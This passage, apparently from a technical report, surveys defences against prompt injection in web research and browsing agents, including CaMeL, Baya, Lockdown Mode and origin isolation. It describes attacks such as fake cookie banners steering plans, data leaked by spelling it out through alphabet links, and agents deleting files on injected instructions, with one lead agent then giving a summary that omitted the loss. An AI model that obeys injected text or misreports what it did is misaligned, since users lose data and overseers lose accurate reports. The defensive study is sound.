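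*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies separate reading to factual questions. Its system, RobustRAG, divides the passages from a search into groups and has a model answer the question from each group alone. In one version, software counts how many answers contain each keyword and gives the frequent keywords to a model that writes the final answer without seeing the passages.

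In tests with three language models, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. Without an attack, the system correctly answered 71% of the questions in the RealtimeQA set, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the answer would provably stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. The work focused on cases with few malicious passages, such as one in ten.

These are the closest available figures for how much isolated reading reduces accuracy, but no published test appears to measure this for a quarantined reader on open-web research questions. The models that Xiang and colleagues used, such as GPT-3.5, are now old, and short factual questions are a favorable case because each group of passages may contain the whole answer. Research questions can require comparing sources, and a reader that sees only one source can't notice that two reviewers are describing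 different versions of the same laptop.

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, adds that methods like this assume most of the evidence is honest. They can fail when an attacker publishes several pages that support one another, and they don't cover research in which one page leads to the next search.

### Unknown sites and answers in prose

Masking works best on a site whose owner the user trusts. Nikolić and colleagues assume an honest owner, arguing that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic and that visiting a malicious site is dangerous anyway. But a researcher often needs something from outside those domains, like the repair forum with a thread about failing hinges. Opening a malicious page is also much less dangerous for an agent in a sandbox with none of the user's logins. For unknown sites, where a research agent most needs masking's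 guarantee, the team suggests falling back on filters and similar defenses, which don't provide it.

The strict alternative is to treat everything on an unknown site as untrusted, as Zverev and colleagues do. The agent then sees a page of placeholders and has to learn everything through typed questions. It can ask whether the thread mentions a defect, and whether the defect is in the screen, the battery or the keyboard. If the defect is in the hinge and nobody thought to list it, the best available answer is "other". Typed questions work well for checking what the agent already suspects, but research should also turn up things nobody expected.

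The agent also has to use what it reads to decide what to do next. A forum post might name the supplier of the faulty hinge, and the obvious next step is to search for that name. A typed answer can't return a name that isn't already on the list. The controller could insert the name into a search without showing it to the planner, but the planner would then be requesting a search for a name it hasn't seen. *Security of Deep Research Agents* says that strict separation fits research badly because a research plan depends on the data the agent finds.

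The user usually also wants prose, such as an explanation of why the hinge fails and how sure the owners are. The approval fallback would let such text through, but in a hundred-page research task she might have to approve an extract from nearly every page, and would probably soon stop reading the extracts.

The Dual LLM pattern can produce prose without these approvals, since the controller can put each reader's summary straight into the report. The report would then be a series of separate summaries that no model had compared. A final quarantined model could read them all and write a proper report, and without tools it still couldn't access the user's accounts. But it would read the hostile page's summary with the others, so a single source could again change the report's claims about every laptop.

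## Can one agent research while another acts?

A model without tools can write a report from hostile pages, and the worst it can produce is a bad report. A developer can build a system around this by splitting the work between two agents. The *researcher* searches and reads the web but can't act on the user's accounts. The *actor* can buy, send or change things, but it works from the researcher's report and never opens a web page.

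### A researcher with nothing to steal

For the laptop purchase, the researcher gets the user's request, a search tool and a tool for reading pages. It has no logins, no access to her mailbox and no way to submit a form. The actor has her shop account and delivery address and can place an order, but it has no search tool. If a review contains an instruction to search her mailbox, the researcher can't follow it. The researcher can still leak whatever she typed, such as her budget, through the URLs it requests.

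Many research products already work roughly like the researcher. According to *Security of Deep Research Agents*, deep research agents such as OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research mostly just read the web, so the harm they do comes mainly from their reports. But some recent products also send emails, fill in forms or write code, which combines both roles in one agent. The sandboxed research assistant in Meta's Rule of Two is close to a read-only researcher, but it can fill in forms.

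The clearest published guidance for developers is *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes researchers at Google, IBM and ETH Zurich. It starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The team adds that the agent's output also shouldn't cause harm later, for example through a link that leaks data or text that manipulates another agent.

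Splitting the roles helps only if the researcher has no tools that can change things. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a lead agent asked other agents for Python advice from a web page that contained an instruction to delete a file. One agent fetched the page and deleted the file. A second agent, assigned to check the first one's work, read the same page and carried out the same deletion. The lead agent accepted both answers and gave the user a confident summary that didn't mention the missing file. The two agents that read the page didn't need to be able to delete files to summarize it.

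A computer-checked proof in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) supports a similar rule for a single agent. If the software removes every tool an injection could misuse as soon as the agent reads something untrusted, and never restores them, the agent meets the paper's definition of security. The proof covers injections that each trigger one tool call, on a schedule set in advance. It excludes tools whose reply depends on the call. A search engine's results depend on the query, so the proof doesn't seem to cover a working research agent directly.

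### Three ways to hand over the findings

The actor never visits a web page, but text from untrusted pages can still reach it through the researcher's report. Under Meta's rule, an actor that reads a free-text report has all three risky properties, because it processes untrusted input, has private data and can act. The safety of the split therefore depends on how the researcher passes its findings to the actor.

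| Handover | What hostile text can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Give the actor an instruction | Nothing |
| Fixed form | Pick a bad option from those the form allows | Explanations, and any finding that has no field |
| A person reads and decides | Mislead the person | Automation of the last step |

If the researcher passes free text to the actor, the actor is exposed to the same kind of attack as the researcher. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of multi-agent web systems, lists injections that enter through one agent and hijack the actions of others. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) describes attacks that imitate error messages, which agents have to respond to in order to finish their work. Every arrangement of agents in its tests was vulnerable. Free-form summaries stopped almost every attack in Cheng and Tsao's email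 experiment, but those attacks were not designed to survive a summary.

The wording of the actor's task also matters. The report has little influence if the task is "order the X14 from this shop if it costs less than $1,200", but it determines everything if the task is "do what the report recommends". Ma and colleagues measured the effect of wording on AgentDojo, with ordinary tool results instead of reports. With GPT-4o-mini and no defense, the standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let the content determine the action. For the two kinds of more precise request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%.

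A fixed form with no field for prose closes this route. The researcher could return a number from the shop's catalog, and ordinary code could check that the number exists and that the price is within budget. The actor would then receive only the catalog number. A hostile review might still lead the researcher to choose the wrong laptop. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that risk in a similar design for recommending products, since an attacker could get the same result by writing a glowing review.

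A form also loses information. For a coding agent that needs online documentation, the team suggests having a quarantined model turn each page into a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. An injection is unlikely to get through this format, but it leaves out the explanations and examples, which programmers often need most. In the laptop case, a catalog number can't convey the advice to buy only a machine made after March.

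When a person reads the report and decides what to do, nothing is lost in this way, and the actor's instruction comes from her rather than from the web. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful user can miss data hidden in invisible characters. Those warnings apply mostly to users who must confirm one step after another. Someone buying a laptop makes one decision that she cares about, and can check the model and price on the shop's own site. A wrong but convincing report could still mislead her, and clicking a link in the report could still expose her to harm.

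For a single action, such as a purchase, it makes sense to have the user decide. A service that places thousands of orders a day can't ask a person about each one, so its research agent needs to report to the acting agent through a form with fixed fields. Passing free text straight to the acting agent is hard to justify in either case.

### Committing to a plan before reading

Separating the researcher from the actor keeps hostile text away from the actor's tools, but it doesn't limit what the researcher does with its own tools. A stricter design has the model decide on every action before it reads anything untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, several of which work this way.

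| Pattern | Rule | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a set list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing about the choice of action |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its actions before reading anything untrusted | The content that goes into those actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document, and the system combines only checked results | The result for that one document |
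| Dual LLM | The planner refers to untrusted text only by a variable's name | What the variable contains |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program in advance | The values the program works with |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Depends on the other defenses, since this one is aimed at hostile prompts |

The action selector is useless for research because the model never sees the results of its actions. Plan-then-execute is more flexible. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one message to the boss's address. An injected calendar entry can't add a second message or change the recipient, but it can change the message's contents.

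An attacker can misuse even a short list of harmless-looking actions. In the team's example, an assistant commits to using only two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. An injection could make it find confidential files and move them to a public folder. A plan that also specifies the files and folder would prevent this, but only if those details are available before the assistant starts.

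### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known version of the code-then-execute pattern. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how it works and how it fixes a flaw in his Dual LLM pattern.

The flaw can appear when a user asks her assistant to send Bob the document he asked for at their last meeting, and says that his email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. A Dual LLM planner has its reader put the address in a variable, then sends the document to whatever address the variable contains. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes, the reader can return the attacker's address, and the planner will send the document there while following its plan exactly.

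CaMeL's planner turns the request into a program, written in a restricted version of the Python language. For Bob's document, it might look like this:

```python
notes = get_meeting_notes()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
document = get_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and gives each value tags, called *capabilities* in CaMeL, that show its source and who may read it. Here `address` came from `notes`, so it is no more trustworthy than the notes are. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. One policy allows `send_email` only if the recipient is trusted or the user approves. If the address in the notes belongs to a stranger, the interpreter asks the user before sending the document.

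The planner sees only the user's request, so the company that runs the planning model never receives her notes. The reader has an easier job and can be a smaller model on her own computer. But someone has to write and update the policies, and overly strict ones produce a stream of approval requests. The CaMeL paper acknowledges both problems and says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Willison was still impressed, because CaMeL was the first defense he had seen that offered strong guarantees without adding another model to look for attacks.

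In independent tests on AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of ten defenses. Rewording an injection doesn't get past it, provided the policies are right. But when there was no attack, CaMeL reduced task completion more than any other defense on four of the five models. Two of the other defenses, the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced it by a quarter to a half on every model, so CaMeL must have reduced it by more than a quarter on those four.

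*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly written attack cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defense and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a filter, let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of the tasks. All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there were probably about 40 cases. The difference between 2.5% and 7.5% could therefore be just two attacks, but the difference in completed tasks is far too large to be chance.

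Some of the lost tasks can't be done with a fixed plan. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL's plan never changes during a task, which may rule out tasks in a changing environment. *AgentArmor* (2025) notes that systems which separate planning from execution can't help when the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds. The user who wants her printer set up according to the manufacturer's website needs the agent to do this.

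### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

AgentDojo's tools have clear meanings, such as sending an email to a named person. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has actions like "click here", which might open a menu or delete a file depending on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting. Its system, CaMeL-NOVA, writes the whole plan at once, without looking at the screen.

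The planner has to prepare for many possible screens. At each step, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A second quarantined call then compares the description with something the planner expected, such as a cookie banner, and returns yes or no. The answer selects one of the branches the planner has already written. An average plan has 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo. About half of each plan is alternatives that a given run never uses.

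Foerster and colleagues report that the system retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counting a task as a success if any of five attempts works. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they used 109 tasks, which appear to be the ones the model could do without the defense. CaMeL-NOVA succeeded on 62 of them in five attempts and on 31, or 28%, in one. A user who can't tell which of five attempts worked should expect a success rate closer to 28%.

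The loss was much smaller with UI-TARS, a weaker open model. In one attempt, the defended agent solved 51 of the 339 automatically scorable tasks, while the undefended agent solved about 60. The defended agent's separate planner does not see the screen, but it is a strong model, which partly makes up for this. The whole system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A variant that called the planner again at each step used 29.6 times as many.

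CaMeL-NOVA needs no preparation for individual websites, although Foerster and colleagues put as much engineering into its planning instructions as others have put into whole agent frameworks. In return, no text on the screen can add an action to the plan, but an attacker can still affect which branch the agent takes, an attack the team calls *branch steering*.

For example, nearly every plan for browsing includes a step that finds and dismisses cookie banners. The team put a fake banner inside an advertisement, and the vision model identified it as the cookie banner. The agent followed its plan, clicked the fake banner, and landed on a site the attacker had chosen. Checking the page's code stopped this attack in simple advertisements but not in more elaborate ones, and a second model couldn't reliably separate fake banners from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks. An advertiser could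 use the same method to send a research agent to the advertiser's own product page without giving the agent any instructions.

### Turning websites into functions

Branch steering works because a person or model has to decide at run time what a click will do. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) propose that agents not use the screen at all. Each website would offer documented functions, such as one that searches the catalog and another that adds an item to the cart. The planner would write a program using those functions before the program contacts the live site.

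To see how many tasks would suit this approach, six annotators reviewed the 860 tasks in WebArena, the benchmark of simulated websites. Without running an agent, they considered whether someone could write the program for each task in advance, given only the request and a complete, trustworthy set of functions. They judged that 699 tasks (81%) needed no language model while the program ran. The other 161 needed a quarantined model to interpret some text, and no task needed a new plan along the way.

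The Wikipedia tasks are more informative about research than the total is. Of those 23 tasks, 21 needed a model to interpret text, for instance to find a person's birthplace in an article. Most of the other WebArena tasks are errands on a single site, where the user already knows what she wants done.

The assumption of complete functions is also far from realistic. The interface for WebArena's forum has only 16 functions, which are enough for 33% of the tasks on that site. Programs are brittle too. If a user misspells "furniture", a program may search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop, whereas an ordinary agent would notice and try again.

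Several of the same researchers then built such a system, Baya, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A coding model receives the request and searches a catalog of the site's functions. It writes a Python program and tests it against imitation responses, with no network access. A separate process then runs the program on the real site. If the program fails, the coding model may revise it up to three times, but it sees only error messages produced by trusted code, such as "invalid filter field". A message that quoted a review or a username could carry an injection back to the coding model.

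The two comparison agents in the table choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. Task completion for Baya and these two agents is averaged over 581 tasks and three models. The attack tests used 84 cases from WASP. The last row shows results for the masking system of Nikolić and colleagues, which Chow and colleagues could run only on GitLab.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Began to follow the injection | Cost per task | Time per task |
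|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| Step by step, with browser and site functions | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Step by step, with browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |
| Masking, on GitLab only | 75.3% | 0% | $4.01 | 469 seconds |

Defended agents rarely finish more tasks than undefended ones, but Baya did, probably in part because a program handles long lists better than an agent that clicks through them page by page. The advantage depends on the model. Baya's completion rate was 22.9 percentage points higher than that of the better of the two step-by-step agents with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 2.4 points higher with GPT-5.6 Luna. Baya did worse where the website offers a shortcut. For example, reordering an item takes one click in the shop's order history, while Baya's program has to find the old order, create a cart and fill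 in the shipping details.

The attack figures overstate Baya's practical advantage because they count agents that started to follow the injection, and attackers almost never reached their final goal against any of the agents. The only success rate above zero was 5.6%, for one model on the forum. Baya's zero is still more reliable than the others', because no injected wording can add an operation to a program that already exists. Baya also didn't keep its lead in completed tasks in every part of the attack test. On the forum, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 61.1% of the users' tasks, compared with 91.7% and 100% for the step-by-step agents.

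The table omits the largest burden, which is preparing the functions for each site. Chow and colleagues built them by hand. GitLab already had 1,028 functions, but the researchers still had to work out many undocumented rules, such as the shop requiring a size and color before adding clothing to a cart. On the forum, they wrote browser scripts for voting, replying and other actions that had no function. Someone must also update all this when a site changes.

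A model could explore the site and write the functions more cheaply, but Piet and colleagues warn that it would read strangers' text as it worked. An injection in that text could then end up inside a function that every later program trusts.

That work may be worthwhile for a company whose agents use the same five sites every day, but it isn't practical for research that visits a hundred sites, most of them once. Baya's evaluation also left out the 31 tasks that involve more than one site. Only 11 of 627 generated programs showed any website content to a language model. Baya succeeds largely by avoiding the need for a model to read pages, but a research agent has to read them.

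### Research that changes direction

Suppose a user asks which laptop under $1,200 is most likely to last four years. A planner that can't read the web might write a sensible program that takes the five best-selling models, finds ten reviews of each, has a quarantined reader score the reviews for durability, and recommends the model with the best median score.

In the seventh review, an owner mentions that the hinge broke and that the manufacturer has since changed its hinge supplier. A good researcher would drop the plan, look up the old supplier, find out which other laptops use its hinges, and check whether the shop's stock dates from before the change. The program includes none of these steps because the planner didn't know about the supplier when it wrote the program, so the program records a low score for that review and moves on to the eighth.

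Beurer-Kellner and colleagues notice the same problem in an agent that answers questions from a database. If the model can't see the results of its query, it can't judge whether they are enough to answer the question. *Security of Deep Research Agents* concludes more generally that fixing the sequence of actions in advance can protect actions outside the research, such as sending the finished report, but not the direction of the research.

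A defender of fixed plans could reply that the planner can prepare for surprises in general terms. It could write a loop like this one:

```text
repeat up to 30 times:
    query = the reader's suggestion for the next search, given the notes
    pages = search(query)
    notes = notes + the reader's summary of the pages
```

This program would find the hinge supplier. Its steps never change, and no page can make it do anything except search and take notes. But the reader now chooses every query after reading untrusted pages, so a hostile page can direct the remaining searches towards sites that praise the attacker's laptop. Piet and colleagues recognize that a program with enough of this freedom becomes an ordinary agent. The fixed plan still guarantees that the agent can only search and read, but a research agent without accounts or write tools gives the same guarantee with much less work.

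*Security of Deep Research Agents* describes a defense called root-query anchoring, which keeps follow-up searches close to the original question. In a small test of ten queries, it reduced the rate at which hostile documents contaminated the research from 38.5% to 18.3%. However, the defense can't easily distinguish a hijacked search from a useful one. If the question is about the best laptop, it could block a useful search for a hinge supplier because the two have little in common, but allow a search for "most durable laptop" that a manufacturer planted.

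The objection is weaker when it is clear in advance what to look up. A program can collect the price, weight and battery life of five named laptops by following a fixed plan, and it will do so more consistently than an agent that decides what to do after each page. Foerster and colleagues found that many computer tasks that seemed to require constant observation could be planned in advance. But most tasks in these benchmarks have a known goal and a known place to look. Piet and colleagues themselves prefer step-by-step agents for exploratory tasks and for work across many sites, and most open-web research fits that description.

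When a program can't handle something, they suggest either stopping or, if the user agrees, continuing step by step with fewer permissions, such as read-only access. Chow and colleagues would return control to the user, who can then make a new request. Research could proceed in rounds this way, with the agent reporting the broken hinge and the user deciding whether to pursue the supplier. Her instruction would be trustworthy, but she would have to stay involved, and a hostile page could still influence her through the agent's report.

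Most users would do better to fix only the actor's plan in advance and leave the researcher's open. Before the research begins, the actor can commit to ordering one laptop from the user's usual shop, for less than $1,200, with delivery to her saved address, leaving only the catalog number to be filled in. The researcher can then follow any lead it finds about the hinge supplier, and what it reads can affect only which laptop the actor orders.

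## What should a browsing agent be prevented from doing?

A research agent that can't act on the user's accounts still needs to open pages, and the usual tools can do more than that. A browser can also submit forms, run scripts and keep its user logged in. Even a tool that only fetches pages sends a message to a stranger's server with every fetch. A developer can remove most of these abilities from a research session, but each restriction makes some research harder.

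| Power | What removing it prevents | What research loses |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-in accounts | Actions in the user's name, and theft of what her accounts contain | Subscriptions and private documents |
| Submitting forms | Posts, orders and messages, and leaks typed into a field | Databases that answer only through a form |
| Opening addresses the model composed | Leaks inside the address | Adjusting an address to reach a page no link leads to |
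| Loading images | Leaks inside an image's address | Charts, photographs and scanned pages |
| Downloads | Harmful files, and leaks inside a file's address | Spreadsheets and datasets |
| Running code with network access | Leaks that bypass the browser's checks | Analysis that fetches its own data |
| Visiting unrelated sites | Data from one site reaching another | Unexpected sources |

The user's logins are the most dangerous item in the table, and often the easiest to do without. *Mind the Web* (2025) points out that an agent installed as a browser extension inherits the user's logged-in sessions. The agent mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser also works with the user's context and data, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). An agent that the laptop buyer asks to read reviews may be able to open her mailbox. Running it in a separate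 browser with no logins prevents this, and she loses little because laptop reviews are public. An agent surveying the medical literature for a doctor would lose access to the journals she subscribes to, but she could download those papers herself and give them to the agent.

### How a page request carries private data

A web address can hold information as well as a location. In this made-up example, the text after the question mark tells the server which page of reviews to send:

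```text
https://hinge-reviews.example/x14?page=2
```

An attacker can have the agent put the user's postcode in a web address in place of a number. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, so the attacker only has to read the log. The request can happen in the background, when the software loads an image or previews a link, so the user may never notice.

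Limiting an agent to well-known sites isn't enough to prevent this, for two reasons OpenAI gives. Many legitimate sites have redirects, so a link can start on a trusted site and forward the agent to the attacker's. A strict list of allowed sites also produces frequent warnings, which can train people to click through without thinking.

Software can also match addresses to the list incorrectly. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, checked only whether an address started with a trusted name. An attacker could register a longer name with the same beginning, and the agent might then send requests there without the user's consent. Anthropic has fixed the flaw.

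### Opening only known addresses

Before ChatGPT's agent opens an address, OpenAI's software checks whether that exact address was already public, which is a narrower test than whether the site is trustworthy. It looks for the address in a record built by a separate program, which crawls the web as a search engine does and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If it finds a match, it loads the page. Otherwise, it tells the agent to try another website, or warns the user that the link may include information from their conversation and lets them decide.

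An address that an attacker gets the agent to build from the buyer's postcode will normally have no match, because nobody published it beforehand. The check also lets the agent read an obscure repair forum that would never be on a list of trusted sites. It probably holds up some harmless pages too, such as a thread started this morning or a results page that a database creates for a single query.

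OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it also covers page visits in Atlas, and both searches and page visits in Deep Research. If a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation, the software either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks her to confirm. Google's Chrome has a similar limit. Parker says that under a fixed rule, any address the model writes must be known and public.

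Anthropic's tool for developers checks each address against the conversation instead of an index of the web. According to the documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that the user provided or that earlier searches and fetched pages returned, so it can't compose its own. The tool also rejects any address longer than 250 characters. Developers can restrict it to certain sites and cap the number of pages it fetches. Anthropic warns that some risk remains and advises against combining the tool with sensitive data when Claude is processing untrusted input.

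Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul got around this rule in the Claude chat application. Paul built a site whose pages contained links for the letters of the alphabet, and persuaded Claude to spell out information about the user by following these links one at a time. Every address had appeared on a page that Claude had already fetched, so the tool allowed each request. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude knew from earlier conversations.

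As with typed answers, a choice among 26 links carries up to log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so spelling out a ten-letter name takes ten page requests. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and stopped the tool from following links inside the pages it fetches. This fixes the problem but makes research harder. If a forum thread links to the manufacturer's repair bulletin, the agent now has to search for the bulletin.

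Checking addresses against a public index may have a similar weakness. An attacker could publish a page for each letter and wait for the crawler to record them. Each address would then be public, but the order in which the agent visits them could still spell out a name. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. A cap on visits to any one unfamiliar site would slow this leak, although an attacker could spread the pages over several sites. Starting the research agent in a new conversation with memory switched off is more reliable, because the agent then has nothing private to leak beyond the request.

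### Reading from a stored copy of the web

If the agent reads copies of pages that its provider has already saved, its requests go to the provider, and the attacker's server receives nothing. A request for a composed address fails because the provider has no saved page for it. This works only if the software refuses to fetch missing pages from the live web. Anthropic's fetch tool also stores pages, but it does so to save time and fetches live pages when needed, so its stored pages don't provide this protection.

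OpenAI's Lockdown Mode uses stored pages to prevent leaks. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for organizations such as companies and schools, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. It is an optional setting for people at unusual risk, such as executives, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists what changes:

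| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only, so results may be limited, out of date or missing |
| Images from the web | Off, though users can still upload and generate images |
| Deep research | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access |
| File downloads | Off, though ChatGPT can still work on files the user uploads |
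| Connected apps, personal accounts | No live access, and no changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps, managed workspaces | The administrator decides |
| Memory and file uploads | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | Unchanged |

These restrictions don't depend on the model recognizing an attack. If an injected instruction tells ChatGPT to send the user's address to a stranger's site, the browsing tool can't make the request. But OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, because connected apps and unforeseen combinations of features still pose risks. It advises administrators to avoid letting an app, even a trusted one, make changes unless they are sure that an attacker couldn't see the result.

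Lockdown Mode is a poor fit for research. It switches off the feature that OpenAI built for long research tasks and leaves the user with ordinary chat and old stored copies of web pages. A review from last month can answer the question about hinges, but the buyer also wants today's price. An injection in a stored page can still change the recommendation, just as one in a live page could. Neither the announcement nor the help page gives figures for how many attacks the mode stops or how much worse the answers become.

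A less drastic rule would have a research agent read stored pages by default and open a live page only when its exact address is public. No published test appears to compare research quality under the two rules.

### What search queries reveal

Using stored pages keeps sites from seeing what the agent reads, but an outside search provider still receives every query. A company that logs the traffic or the maker of a browser extension may receive the queries too. None of these parties needs to plant an injection to see them. In the example of the lawyer whose client secretly plans to buy a company, a few queries about that company's debts and patents might reveal the plan.

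*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such an observer can learn. Each of its 1,001 tasks is a chain of questions in which one answer is needed to find the next, and 790 of the tasks require both a company's private documents and the public web. In one example, the agent first searches the web for the 2020 growth in online traffic at a company, Lee's Market. It finds the figure, 15%, in a private document, then searches for something else that reached 15% to answer the next question. No single query reveals the growth rate, but someone who sees all the queries can work it out.

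A second language model played the observer. It saw only the queries, in order, and tried to infer what the agent was researching, the answers to specific private questions, and true statements about the company that nobody had asked it for. The main measure, *privacy leakage*, is the share of tasks in which the observer got at least one private answer or statement fully or partly right.

The team then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways. The first rewarded only good research, and the second also penalized queries that revealed private information.

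| Version of the model | Whole task correct | Privacy leakage | Web queries per task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before this training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for research only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for research and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

The model trained only for research got better partly by searching more, and its almost twice as many queries gave the observer more to combine. The individual queries were probably no more revealing than before. If each had an independent chance of giving something away, that chance would be about 10% before training and 9% after it. This result comes from training one model, so it doesn't show that more capable models always leak more.

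Privacy training worked by changing what the queries contained. The share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that included a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. Telling the original model to avoid leaks was much less effective. Leakage was still 25.5%, and most of the reduction came from the model searching less. A developer who can't retrain the model can have software delete every name from a query before sending it. Combined with privacy training, this cut leakage to 1.1%, but the model completed only 52.6% of the tasks. In product research the loss could be far greater, because a query about the X14's hinge is useless without "X14".

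The 6.5% also depends on the observer. When Claude Opus 4.7 played the observer on 100 of the tasks, it found leaks in 14.3% of them after privacy training and 75.7% after training for research only. But Gurung and colleagues gave the observer every query from a single task, already separated from everyone else's searches, which is more than many real observers would have. Even so, an agent that reads the lawyer's client files shouldn't also write the web queries unless she would trust the search provider with those files.

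### Keeping sites apart

Browsers have long used the *same-origin policy* to prevent a script on one page from reading data that belongs to a different origin. For example, the policy keeps a hostile page from reading the user's bank balance in another tab. Two pages share an origin only if the scheme, host and port of their addresses all match, so the `http` and `https` versions of the same page have different origins.

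An agent can undo this protection without breaking any of the browser's rules, because it reads the bank's page and the hostile page into the same context and can then type into either page. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that this can happen even without an attacker. They embedded one site's page in a frame on another site and asked the agent to summarize the whole page into a text box. In every run, the agent copied the framed site's data into the outer page. It never made this mistake when it visited two clean pages one after the other.

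Leaks were common when the second page contained an injection. BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, running GPT-5.4, leaked private data from the first page in 81% to 100% of runs when the hostile page imitated a Google Form, depending on the type of private page, and in 3% to 42% when it imitated Reddit. One reason may be that people expect to enter personal details in a form, so the request looks normal there.

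For *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested the agents in seven commercial browsers at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They built simple test sites and asked the agents what they could see and do. Atlas appears twice because it has two modes.

| Browser | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages | Runs its own scripts in pages |
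|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | After switching to agent mode | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
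| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |

An agent that can read another site's frame and type into the page around it can steal data from one site for the other. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did this in both directions with Atlas's agent mode. A page took text from a frame inside it, and a frame took text from the page around it. On a real site, that frame might be an advertisement. Comet, Chrome and Claude for Chrome had the abilities this requires, but the researchers didn't find an injection that worked on them. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could also read what the user had typed into a password field.

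OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete injection attack. The objection is partly fair, because the researchers tested whether agents obey a page by asking them to do what it said, and an attacker can't count on a user doing that. But they set out to learn what a hijacked agent could reach, which doesn't depend on how well the model is trained. Callahan reports that Zenity Labs, a security company, later demonstrated complete injection attacks, in August 2026, that hijacked Atlas, Comet, Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Copilot in Edge when they visited a page.

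Firefox's agent had the safest design in the Washington test, and also the least capable. It receives only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicks a button to summarize the page. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In a later summary, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise proceeding with caution, and they warn particularly about Claude for Chrome because it can run its own scripts in any page.

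### Chrome's origin sets and SOPGuard

Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, and Chrome's developers have designed a way to do so. Parker explains that, for each task, a gating function sorts sites into two sets. The agent can only read sites in the first set, but can also click and type on sites in the second. It can't see content from any other site, including an advertisement in a frame from an unrelated company. A hijacked agent could therefore send what it has read only to sites in the second set, or leak it in the web addresses it requests.

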